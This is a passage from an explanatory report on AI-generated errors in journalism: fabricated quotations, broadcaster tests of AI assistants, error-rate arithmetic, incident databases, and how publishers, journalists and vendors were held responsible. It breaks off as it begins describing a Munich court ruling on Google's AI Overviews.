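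Personal responsibility also affects how well people check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors of this kind. A newsroom would probably print more unchecked quotations if it told its staff that nobody was to blame for them.

But carelessness explains only how a false quotation got into a draft, not why nobody else stopped it. Every newsroom has people who are ill or in a hurry. Suppose a newsroom's reporters take 10,000 quotations a year from AI tools and fail to check one in a thousand. Even that careful a staff will leave 10 quotations unchecked each year. Whether readers see the false ones depends on whether anyone else compares quotations with their sources. At the Times and Ars, no such comparison stopped the false quotation before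 publication.

The people involved also included a bureau chief and a specialist in AI, who don't fit the usual picture of carelessness. Peter Vandermeersch, a former Ireland chief executive of the newspaper group Mediahuis, used AI-written summaries and published fabricated quotations from them, "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. One of the people he misquoted argues in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability. In Norway, the news agency NTB withdrew a report about the telecoms company Telenor, according to Journalisten's *NTB withdrew a lawsuit with false quotes and a false source* (2025).

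This list shows that seniority isn't much protection against the mistake. Relying on a publisher's best people to be careful has already failed several times. The list can't show that senior journalists make the mistake more often than others, because well-known people and outlets are more likely to be caught.

Cyca objects to the focus on checking for a different reason. She considers copying quotations from generative AI into an article a more serious fault than the haste suggested by the Times's wording, whether or not anyone planned to check them. The argument is strong for quotations, because if reporters may take them only from the original recording or document, there is no separate check for a tired person to skip. It would be harder to apply to a tool like McClatchy's, which is designed to rewrite whole stories, including their quotations.

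The Bee is also the case that individual carelessness explains least well. The company chose the tool, told reporters that it didn't change facts and had them review the result, which they did. They didn't secretly use a chatbot or ignore a rule. More than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists have joined a protest over the tool, and reporters in the union have been withholding their bylines from the stories it generates.

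## How often do AI systems get the news wrong?

The public learned of the muddled sentence in the Sacramento Bee because someone noticed it and a journalist wrote about it. Most of the other incidents came to light in much the same way, so they show how errors happen but can't show how often. An error rate requires two numbers:

error rate = texts with an error ÷ all texts checked

A list of incidents undercounts errors, because it leaves out those that nobody noticed or publicised. It also doesn't show how many summaries were accurate, because accurate summaries don't get reported.

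A list of exposed errors can rank publishers in the wrong order. Suppose one site publishes 100 AI summaries, 10 of them wrong, and another publishes 10,000, 100 of them wrong. If readers expose one error in ten, the first site has one exposed error and the second has ten. The second site looks ten times worse, although its error rate is 1 per cent and the first site's is 10 per cent.

People are also more likely to hear about a funny error, such as an invented novel by Isabel Allende, than about a wrong date in a story on pension funds. A growing list of incidents may mean that AI has become less reliable, that publishers use it more, or that more people are looking for its mistakes.

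To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose texts before knowing which ones contain errors, then count the correct ones too. They have mostly done this with chatbots, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and grade the answer.

### The broadcasters' tests of AI assistants

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave them access to its website and told them to use its articles where possible, and BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). They found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers, according to Advanced Television's *Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025). Factual errors were introduced in 19 per cent of the answers that cited the BBC, and 13 per cent of the quotations credited to BBC articles had different wording or did not appear in the article.

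In October 2025, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported the results of a much larger test. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. A total of 271 journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Answers to extra questions from some broadcasters brought the total to just over 3,000.

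The journalists graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which meant adding a point of view that the source didn't contain. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

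Gemini made several errors in one answer when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were ordinary reporting, altered the quotation, and linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Radio France's reviewer objected that the chatbot was spreading false information in the broadcaster's name.

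Other errors were smaller. Peter Sullivan, a British man, spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC's reviewer called ChatGPT's version "materially inaccurate" and unfair to the police, because it made them seem slower to act than they had been.

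Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31 per cent of answers), accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). The 20 per cent figure for accuracy includes misquotations, which the table shows separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotations, where the answer had any |
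|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

The 45 per cent of answers with a significant issue includes those with correct facts but no direct source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. This matters most for Gemini, which had by far the worst overall result but the lowest share of answers with significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls to about 34 per cent.

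### How far to trust the 45 per cent

The results depended heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters didn't pick questions to trip the assistants up. If anything, they made the test easier, because they had to agree on the questions well in advance and so left out many fast-moving stories, on which assistants do worst.

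The graders worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. Assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences, and the EBU used the results to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. Press Gazette reported that after the BBC's first study, its news chief, Deborah Turness, said the companies were "playing with fire". A reviewer who shares that view may be strict about debatable issues such as missing context. Hiding the assistants' names doesn't prevent this, since it only stops a reviewer from favouring one assistant over another. But each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, which should have removed some of the harshest grades.

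Like CNET's audit, the study didn't compare AI's work with people's, so it can't show how many significant issues the same reviewers would have found in answers written by journalists.

The assistants seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the first study to 37 per cent in the second. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other. However, the questions and product versions had also changed, and the share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent.

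### What tests found in 2026

The EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, at a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the answers used to calculate the figure were more than a year old, and the companies had replaced the models that generated them. Other researchers have newer results.

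*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered them with web search switched on, and 88.1 per cent of their 12,600 answers were right. Scores ranged from 69.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60 per cent on a comparable test.

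That is a big improvement, but people who ask a chatbot about the news don't give it five answers to choose from. When the researchers repeated one day's test without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 70 per cent. People also misremember things and include the mistakes in their questions. When the researchers added a subtle false detail to the questions, models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent dropped to between 19 and 70 per cent. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time.

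NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard uses neutral prompts, prompts that assume the claim is true and prompts designed to get around safeguards. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. By January 2026 it was a little over 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These figures show how chatbots handle prompts built around false claims, but not how often they give false answers to ordinary questions.

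The near doubling is also partly due to chatbots answering more questions. The EBU's report cites NewsGuard's finding that they declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they did answer, the share with a false claim rose from about 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent, roughly half the apparent increase.

Counting refusals as errors can move a system from the top of a ranking to the bottom. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine Chinese search engines, AI search summaries and language models on general facts. When Qwen-Max gave a definite answer, it was right 78.9 per cent of the time, the best result. But it gave one for only 42.7 per cent of the questions, and if the rest count as errors, its score falls to 33.7 per cent, the worst. A reader in a hurry may care more about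 the lower score, but a newspaper should probably care more about the higher one, because printing nothing does less harm than printing a false headline.

The newest test of chatbots is more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR was more cautious about the AI summaries at the top of search results, some of which did worse than others.

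Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, have become more accurate but harder to check. For The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found that 85 per cent of the answers were right in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026. Over the same months, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 per cent.

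Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. The second objection has some merit here, since the questions were about facts such as the year Bob Marley's house became a museum, not about the news. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour also seems to assume that every Google search produces an AI summary. When the EBU considered including these summaries in its 2025 study, it found that Google often didn't show one for questions about current news.

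### Errors in summaries of a single article

All these tests required the software to find its own information. Summarising a page that is already open in a browser is easier, and much closer to what publishers use AI for. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest test of such summaries. The researchers had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model then compared every sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the original article.

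| Browser | Supported by the article | Contradicted by it | Impossible to verify from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

The unverifiable sentences may still be true. When the researchers read 90 summaries themselves, they found little outright fabrication. Most of the problems were loose wording or background that the browser had added. An editor would still have to check that background, because it isn't in the article.

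The 2.5 per cent looks tiny beside the EBU's 20 per cent for accuracy, but one is a share of sentences and the other a share of whole answers. The 90 summaries had about ten sentences each. If that is typical and errors fall at random, the share of summaries with at least one contradicted sentence is

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22 per cent

If errors cluster in a few summaries, the share is lower. Many of the contradictions may also be too small to mislead anyone, so browsers don't necessarily do as badly as the 2025 assistants did. But a company could truthfully describe the same product as 97.5 per cent free of contradictions or as having errors in up to about a fifth of its summaries.

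The browsers also toned down 56 per cent of the articles that expressed anger. Accuracy scores don't count this as an error, though a calm summary of a furious speech leaves out part of what happened.

### Fifteen of Peter Vandermeersch's 53 posts

Tests of chatbots and browsers only measure what the software produces. To find out what publishers print, someone has to check a body of published work, as the Dutch newspaper NRC did with the newsletters of its former editor-in-chief.

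Peter Vandermeersch edited NRC for nine years and later ran the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's fellow for journalism and society (DutchNews, *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*, 2026), and he wrote about the press and democracy in Dutch and English. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of Vandermeersch's article about an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). According to CJR, the article quoted eight people whose words van den Bos could not find in the issue or anywhere else.

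The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports the results of NRC's investigation into posts by the journalist, Vandermeersch. In 15 of the 53 posts, NRC found dozens of quotations that did not appear in the articles and studies he had named as his sources. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements. Mediahuis suspended him in March 2026, and eight of his articles were removed from the Irish Independent's website.

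Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words from his AI summaries as paraphrases. The CJR writer he misquoted replied that there had been nothing to paraphrase, because she had never said anything like that. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports that Vandermeersch had learned months earlier of AI-generated quotations in two of his articles and had not corrected them.

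NRC reported such quotations in 15 of the 53 posts, or 28 per cent. Unlike a list of incidents, this rate also takes into account the 38 posts in which NRC reported none. But it is a poor guide to how often other journalists publish such quotations. NRC examined these posts because someone had already found something wrong, just as CNET audited its 77 articles only after Futurism had exposed problems in one of them. Audits that begin this way tend to find high error rates.

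However, the 28 per cent figure may understate the error rate of Vandermeersch's method. He said he used AI less after discovering the problem, so some of the 53 posts may have involved little or no AI. NRC's figure also covers only quotations, so it excludes errors such as a wrong number in a paraphrase.

### Why a chatbot's error rate doesn't fit a notification or an edited article

Sourcing problems make up much of the EBU's 45 per cent figure, and some AI summaries, such as phone notifications, don't include links to sources. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of all AI news summaries are bad.

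Summarising a notification also involves no search. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 chatbot errors by cause, and 71.5 per cent came from finding the wrong source or no useful one. Errors like the false BBC headlines were much rarer. Chatbots attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation in 67 cases and dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" in 23, a total of 90 out of 12,600 answers, or 0.7 per cent.

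The 0.7 per cent figure doesn't apply to iPhones either. The chatbots could read whole articles and had five answers to choose from, while Apple's much smaller model had to write its own summary of a few short alerts. The true rate for notifications could be well above or below any of the chatbot figures.

For an edited article, the rate also depends on how many errors the editors catch, which a test of the software alone can't measure.

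The only way to know a product's error rate is to test that product. Apple can't see the summaries on people's phones, but news alerts are public, so it could run a random sample of them through the same model and have people compare the summaries with the originals. If 300 summaries contained no errors, Apple could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 summaries without an error.

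## Who noticed the errors, and how long did they stand?

A test can show how often a product gets the news wrong, but the harm from a published error also depends on how long it stands. In most known incidents, the person who noticed the error did not work for the publisher.

### Ten incidents

The table below adds two incidents from Tobitt's list. Crikey, an Australian news site, withdrew a column because its writer had broken the site's rules by using ChatGPT. The Mississippi Free Press withdrew an AI-written opinion column whose author had used a false identity. A blank in the table means that no published account gives a date.

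| Incident | Published | First noticed | Who noticed | Corrected or withdrawn | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET's compound interest explainer | | January 2023 | Rival outlet | 16 January 2023 | |
| Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" summary | 21 November 2024 | | Phone user | | |
| Harper's Bazaar book list | | | Author of a listed book | | |
| Chicago Sun-Times reading list | 18 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Readers | | |
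| New York Times book review | 6 January 2026 | Late March 2026 | Reader | 30 March 2026 | 83 days |
| Crikey column | March 2026 | Same day | AI professor | Next day | 1 day |
| Mississippi Free Press column | 7 April 2026 | | Own editor | | |
| New York Times Poilievre quotation | 14 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 | Reader | 1 May 2026 | 17 days |
| Sacramento Bee's Swalwell story | April 2026 | | Own editor, according to McClatchy | | |
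| Berlingske's drinking water article | May 2026 | | Journalist at a rival paper | | |

Outsiders noticed the errors first in eight of the ten cases. Only three cases have complete information on how long the errors stood, which is too few for an average to mean much.

CNET's explainer was online for at most 66 days before CNET corrected it, because the site's first AI-drafted article appeared on 11 November 2022. Apple never corrected the Netanyahu summary, but it suspended news summaries eight weeks later. The made-up books became widely known on 20 May, when, according to Gizmodo, the author Rachael King posted a photo of the Sun-Times page on the social network Bluesky. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same list five days earlier.

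### One day to notice, sixteen to act

The delay before a correction has two parts:

delay = time to notice + time to act

The New York Times published the false Poilievre quotation on 14 April 2026, and its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, posted about the article on Bluesky. On 15 April a reader named Iris, who had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and not found the quotation, replied to ask where it came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, sixteen days after Iris's reply.

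Iris had done the check that the reporter should have done before publication. The false quotation was dated to a particular month, which limited the number of speeches to search.

A spokesperson told Cyca that the correction was late because the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. This is plausible, and if it's true, the Times acted faster on what it knew than the sixteen days suggest. It might have corrected the article within hours of someone there reading the message. But the reporter had posted about the article on Bluesky, so it was reasonable for a reader to ask about it there. The main problem may have been that a public question to the paper's bureau chief could go unread for two weeks.

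The wait matters because most people read news while it is new. Suppose an article gets 80 per cent as many readers each day as it did the day before. A correction after one day would then come in time for 80 per cent of the article's eventual readers, but one after 17 days would come in time for only about 2 per cent (0.8^17 ≈ 0.02). The 80 per cent is invented, and the Times has not published the article's traffic. Cyca also argues that most of the people who would ever see the article had already read the false version.

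Nearly all of the delay in correcting the book review came before anyone noticed the copied passages. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* reports that a reader contacted the paper in late March about a review published on 6 January. IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated Book Review Copies Guardian* dates the editors' note to 30 March. The passages had stood for more than ten weeks before the tip, and the Times acted within about ten days of it, so a faster corrections desk would have made little difference.

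### Who is well placed to notice

Late in 2024 or early in 2025, a friend told the Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss that his novel *Het Archief* ("The Archive") was on a list of the five best Dutch books of 2024 in the Dutch Harper's Bazaar. Heerma van Voss (2025) recounts in *When Artificial Intelligence Tells Lies* that the magazine described the novel as the story of a young man who discovers an archive of documents after his father's death. In the novel, the father is alive throughout and there is no such archive. The list also described *De Bolle Gogh* ("The Chubby Gogh"), a biography of the film director Theo van Gogh, as the story of a chubby painter called Joris. Both descriptions look like guesses based on the titles.

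Heerma van Voss wrote to the magazine, which took the list down before replying. He then asked ChatGPT about three of the books and got almost the same descriptions. About a week later the magazine sent him a new version with coherent summaries. It didn't mention the old one, which made this a silent edit, a change made without telling readers. The managing editor blamed careless research, never answered his question about AI, and asked him to check the new text about his book, which Heerma van Voss saw as unpaid editing.

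He could tell within a sentence or two that the description was wrong. Someone who hadn't read the novel would have had little reason to doubt it, because many novels are about dead fathers and family secrets. The people a text describes are often the best at catching its errors, but they have to see it first, and he learned about this description from a friend.

The person whose work is copied may never find out. Alex Preston, the freelancer who reviewed Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* for the Times, said an AI tool had put passages from a Guardian review into his draft. FlowingData (2026) relays The Guardian's comparison of the two texts. The Guardian's phrase "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" appeared in the Times with only a comma added, and both reviews described the book as a love song to "a country of contradictions". According to TheWrap, the Times told The Guardian about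 the similarities, which suggests that The Guardian hadn't spotted them.

The reader probably had to know both reviews, which appeared about five months apart, and remember the wording of the first to recognise the passages. Few people could have done this, and fewer would have written to the paper. Searching for the phrase about Stefano would have taken seconds, but people have little reason to search for a phrase unless it seems familiar or suspicious.

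A journalist should also be well placed to notice problems in an article under her name, if she knows it exists. Harrison Dupré reported in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (2026) that one journalist accused Cleveland.com of putting her byline on an AI article without her knowledge while she was on her honeymoon.

Publishers' own staff sometimes notice errors for reasons unrelated to the text. The opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press saw nothing unusual in the false author's column until he received an invoice in a different name. In May 2025, the technology magazine Wired withdrew an article by another invented freelancer after an odd request for payment. Both articles had already passed editing. Salaried reporters don't send invoices, so their errors can't be caught this way.

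### Do outsiders really find most of the errors?

Publishers rarely announce the errors their own staff catch, while a reader who finds one may post it within minutes. Eight out of ten may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks that outsiders find more errors than staff do.

Suppose staff find 60 of a publisher's errors and outsiders find 40. If 5 per cent of the errors staff find become public, along with half of those outsiders find, people will hear about 3 errors found by staff and 20 found by outsiders. Outsiders will then account for 87 per cent of the known errors, although staff found more errors overall. Other invented figures could give a higher or lower percentage, so the eight out of ten can't show who finds most errors.

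The Sacramento Bee case shows how easily a discovery by staff can go unreported. If McClatchy is right, an editor there found the muddled sentence after publication. The paper issued no correction, so the public learned of it only from the Columbia Journalism Review.

Who noticed the errors also depends on whether one counts only the first error found or all of them. Gizmodo pointed out that CNET corrected its compound interest explainer only after Futurism had alerted it to some of the errors. But Futurism had publicly identified problems in only some of the 41 articles that CNET eventually corrected, so CNET's staff probably found most of the faulty articles. Similarly, Business Insider removed 38 essays after Press Gazette had raised doubts about a contributor who had written two of them. Staff can evidently find many problems once they know there is something to look for, but in these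 cases they started looking because an outsider had found the first one.

The known delays are biased because the table can't include errors that nobody has noticed yet, however long they have been online. If one reader had not written in about the book review, its error would still be missing from the table, and the longest delay listed would be 17 days instead of 83. The typical AI error in a published article may therefore stand much longer than the known delays suggest, possibly permanently.

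### How an error gets into the records

Three public records collect such incidents. Press Gazette's tracker is the only one specifically about journalism. It relies on the site's own reporting, other outlets' stories and tips emailed by readers. It is also the only one that deliberately includes some texts that editors stopped before publication, such as articles for The Grind, a Toronto magazine that delayed an issue in June 2025 because it suspected that seven commissioned pieces were AI-written. Cases can take a long time to appear in the tracker. The Harper's Bazaar list was missing from the April 2026 version and had appeared by July, about a year and a half after the event.

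The AI Incident Database covers every kind of harm from AI, from car crashes to fraud. United States law requires aviation incidents to be reported, but there was no such duty for AI when the database began, so its founders relied on press and research reports. The *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the database's contents as "public incidents". Volunteers submit articles and editors decide what qualifies. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84 per cent of the submissions, so the database's contents depend heavily on what those few people read.

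The AI Incident Database also excludes most successful checks. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a fabrication that stays in a private draft and has no consequences normally doesn't count as an incident. If an editor at the Times had played the video and deleted the Poilievre quotation, the case would not have qualified. This is sensible for a database of harm, but it means nobody can use the database to work out how often editors catch errors.

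The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models decide whether the event is an incident, a hazard (something that could lead to an incident) or neither. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This is a problem for errors that people keep writing about.

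For example, the monitor has separate entries for the same CNET articles, which CNET had corrected in January 2023. One is titled *CNET Lays Off Staff After AI-Generated Articles Cause Errors and Plagiarism Scandal*, and another, dated February 2024, is titled *CNET Downgraded by Wikipedia After AI-Generated Content Scandal*. The AI Incident Database has one incident for the articles' factual errors and another for the plagiarism. Counting entries would give at least two incidents from either source, and using the OECD's dates would place one of them more than a year too late.

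Neither database reliably shows how much attention an error received. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, found that the number of reports attached to an incident often depends on how long a single volunteer kept searching. It also found that nearly all the media reports were in English. A mistake in a Flemish magazine is therefore less likely to appear than the same mistake in the New York Times.

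Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an error must pass to be recorded in a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and keep a record. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the errors that reached it, only 1 in 64 would be recorded. The real shares are unknown, but AI news errors can fail at any of these points. For example, a reader may blame a bad book description on a lazy writer, and a false notification disappears once its only reader swipes it away.

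*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the best available check on how much the records miss. The researchers ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, published online in the summer of 2025, through a program that detects AI-written text. It labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and another 4 per cent as a mixture. The researchers then checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second.

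If the 41 per cent holds for all the articles labelled AI-generated, about 4,000 of them contained such a claim, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 allowing for the small sample. The April 2026 version of Press Gazette's tracker listed twelve entries covering more than three years. The comparison is rough, because some entries cover dozens of articles, the detector can be wrong, and many of the 4,000 errors may be too minor for a tracker to include. But the difference is far too large for these problems to explain.

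Human-written articles probably contained more errors in total, because there were far more articles written by humans. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 8,500 of them would have contained an error, though this estimate is based on only five faulty articles and could easily be off by half.

Readers also had little chance of knowing that an error came from AI. In a separate sample of 200 articles flagged for AI use, only seven authors had disclosed it. A reader who spotted a wrong date in one of the other articles would probably have taken it for an ordinary mistake, and might not have reported it.

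## Who was held responsible?

Readers often can't tell that an error came from AI, but the publisher usually can, and must then decide whom to hold responsible. Since 2023, publishers have mostly punished people who used AI on their own initiative, while companies that chose a faulty tool themselves have usually paused or dropped it.

### Who lost work and who lost a tool

| Case | Who chose to use AI | Who controlled the workload or the checks | What happened |
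|---|---|---|---|
| CNET's finance explainers | Red Ventures | Red Ventures and CNET's editors | CNET paused the tool, and its editor-in-chief moved to a senior AI post |
| Apple's false headlines | Apple | Apple | Apple suspended news summaries |
| Gannett's sports reports | Gannett | Gannett | Gannett paused the reports |
| Sacramento Bee's Swalwell story | McClatchy | McClatchy | The Bee removed a sentence |
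| Summer reading list | A freelancer | King Features and the newspapers | King Features dropped the freelancer |
| New York Times book review | A freelancer | The New York Times | The Times dropped the freelancer |
| Ars Technica's false quotations | A reporter | Ars Technica | Ars Technica fired the reporter |
| Berlingske's drinking water article | A journalist, with the paper's own tool | Berlingske | Berlingske suspended the journalist, who later returned to work |
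| Peter Vandermeersch's newsletters | Vandermeersch | Vandermeersch | Mediahuis suspended him |

Companies decided to use AI in the first four cases, and none announced a dismissal over the errors. In the last five, the decision was made by individuals, all of whom lost work, at least temporarily. This covers only cases that became public, so it leaves out any reporter who was warned privately.

Broken rules are a more ordinary explanation for the pattern than scapegoating. At King Features, the Times, Ars Technica and Berlingske, the person held responsible had broken existing rules. By contrast, a company that uses its own tool as it intended breaks none of its own rules. Vandermeersch was held responsible despite having run a newspaper business.

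The unfairness lies more in what the rules cover. Newsrooms write AI rules for the people who use the tools and seldom for the people who set the workload. King Features forbade its freelancers to use AI, but nobody there broke a policy by giving one freelancer so much to write. The Sun-Times circulation department also broke no policy by buying pages that no editor would read, and the paper wrote its rules on outside content only after the scandal.

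Vandermeersch doesn't fit neatly into this division because he had been both an executive and the person using the tool. CJR quotes the Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole, a former colleague, who suspected that the explanation was an executive's habit of watching the bottom line. O'Toole thought the "responsible use of AI" that Vandermeersch was employed to explore really meant finding more jobs to cut. That may be a fair criticism of the industry, but it explains little about a newsletter that Vandermeersch wrote by himself.

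Some editors have accepted part of the blame. Crikey, the Australian site, took down four columns by Jo Tarnawsky, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve the phrasing. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, publicly acknowledged that Crikey should have sent Tarnawsky its ban on AI before she submitted the article but had not, according to Tobitt.

### Sports Illustrated and its supplier

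In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist. One reviewer's biography said he had "spent much of his life outdoors", and his portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots.

The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, blamed its content supplier, AdVon Commerce. Arena denied that AI had written the reviews, but removed them and ended the partnership. AdVon had assured Arena that people wrote and edited all the articles, and that it used software to detect plagiarism and AI text. Arena admitted that AdVon's writers had used false names, supposedly to protect their privacy, and said it did not condone this.

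Two sources told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Their accounts don't establish how AdVon made each review, but Arena's denial is weaker evidence because it relied on an assurance from AdVon, the company under suspicion. Arena also issued the denial on the day the story appeared, so its "initial investigation" can't have been thorough.

The privacy explanation isn't convincing either, because a pen name alone would have hidden a writer's identity. The invented biography about a life outdoors gave readers a reason to trust the advice on camping gear, and it was false no matter who wrote the review.

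Whether AI wrote the reviews matters less than Arena's statement suggested. Even if people wrote every word, Arena had presented invented experts to Sports Illustrated's readers. Arena blamed AdVon, which supplied the reviews, but that did not explain why Arena had accepted them when it said it "continually" monitored its partners. Arena dismissed its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn, the following month, but did not give the reviews as the reason.

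### The byline, the publisher and the maker of the tool

Many newsrooms make the journalist whose name is on the story responsible for checking it. The best reason for this is that the journalist can usually check it with the least effort. The Ars Technica reporter could have searched a blog post in seconds, while an editor who receives a draft can't see which sentences passed through a chatbot. A duty given to one named person is also harder to forget than one that everybody shares, as the summer reading list shows.

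The Sacramento Bee is a hard case for this view because its reporters did the review their employer required and still missed the muddled sentence. If a byline means "I vouch for this", it is reasonable for reporters to withhold theirs from the tool's stories, as reporters there have done, when they can neither refuse the tool nor decide how long to spend checking. The duty makes most sense for people who could have worked differently, and it makes no sense for the invented authors in Belgium.

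Others hold that a publisher should answer for everything it prints. The publisher decides what to buy, how many people to employ and whether to publish text that no one has read. It also earns the money, and its name is the only one most readers know. If it could pass the blame to a supplier, it would have less reason to choose a careful one.

The Sun-Times is a good test of whether a newspaper is responsible for what it publishes, because it had neither written the reading list nor known that AI was involved. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, still counted her own approval of such supplements among the mistakes. A newspaper can answer for a story without having checked it, despite the usual objection that no newspaper can re-report every story it buys from an agency. It can trust Reuters, publish a correction under its own name when Reuters is wrong, and then raise the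 error with Reuters.

The argument for holding publishers responsible does not apply when a publisher's name appears on text it didn't publish. The BBC could not have prevented the false headlines on iPhones, and only Apple could test the software or switch it off for everyone. This is the strongest argument for holding the vendor or platform responsible.

A vendor can also learn from far more errors than any one customer can. If a tool makes a serious error in one text out of 1,000, a publisher that runs 100 texts a month will see an error about every ten months, and may dismiss each one as a fluke. A vendor with 500 such customers could learn of about 50 errors a month, if somebody finds and reports them.

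The argument for holding the vendor responsible is weaker when the tool is a general-purpose chatbot. At Ars Technica, a person turned ChatGPT's paraphrase into a quotation. The argument is stronger in the New York Times case, because the tool's summary of Pierre Poilievre's views looked like a transcript. The tool's maker deserves some blame for that, but so does the reporter who didn't check the summary.

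More than one of these parties can be at fault, and blaming one doesn't excuse the others. Readers should be able to complain to the company that showed them the text, and that company should work out for itself how to divide the blame with its staff and suppliers. A court only has to decide whose statement the false text was.

### Google and the Munich publishers

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich decided that false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, were Google's own (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were a publishing company, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond.

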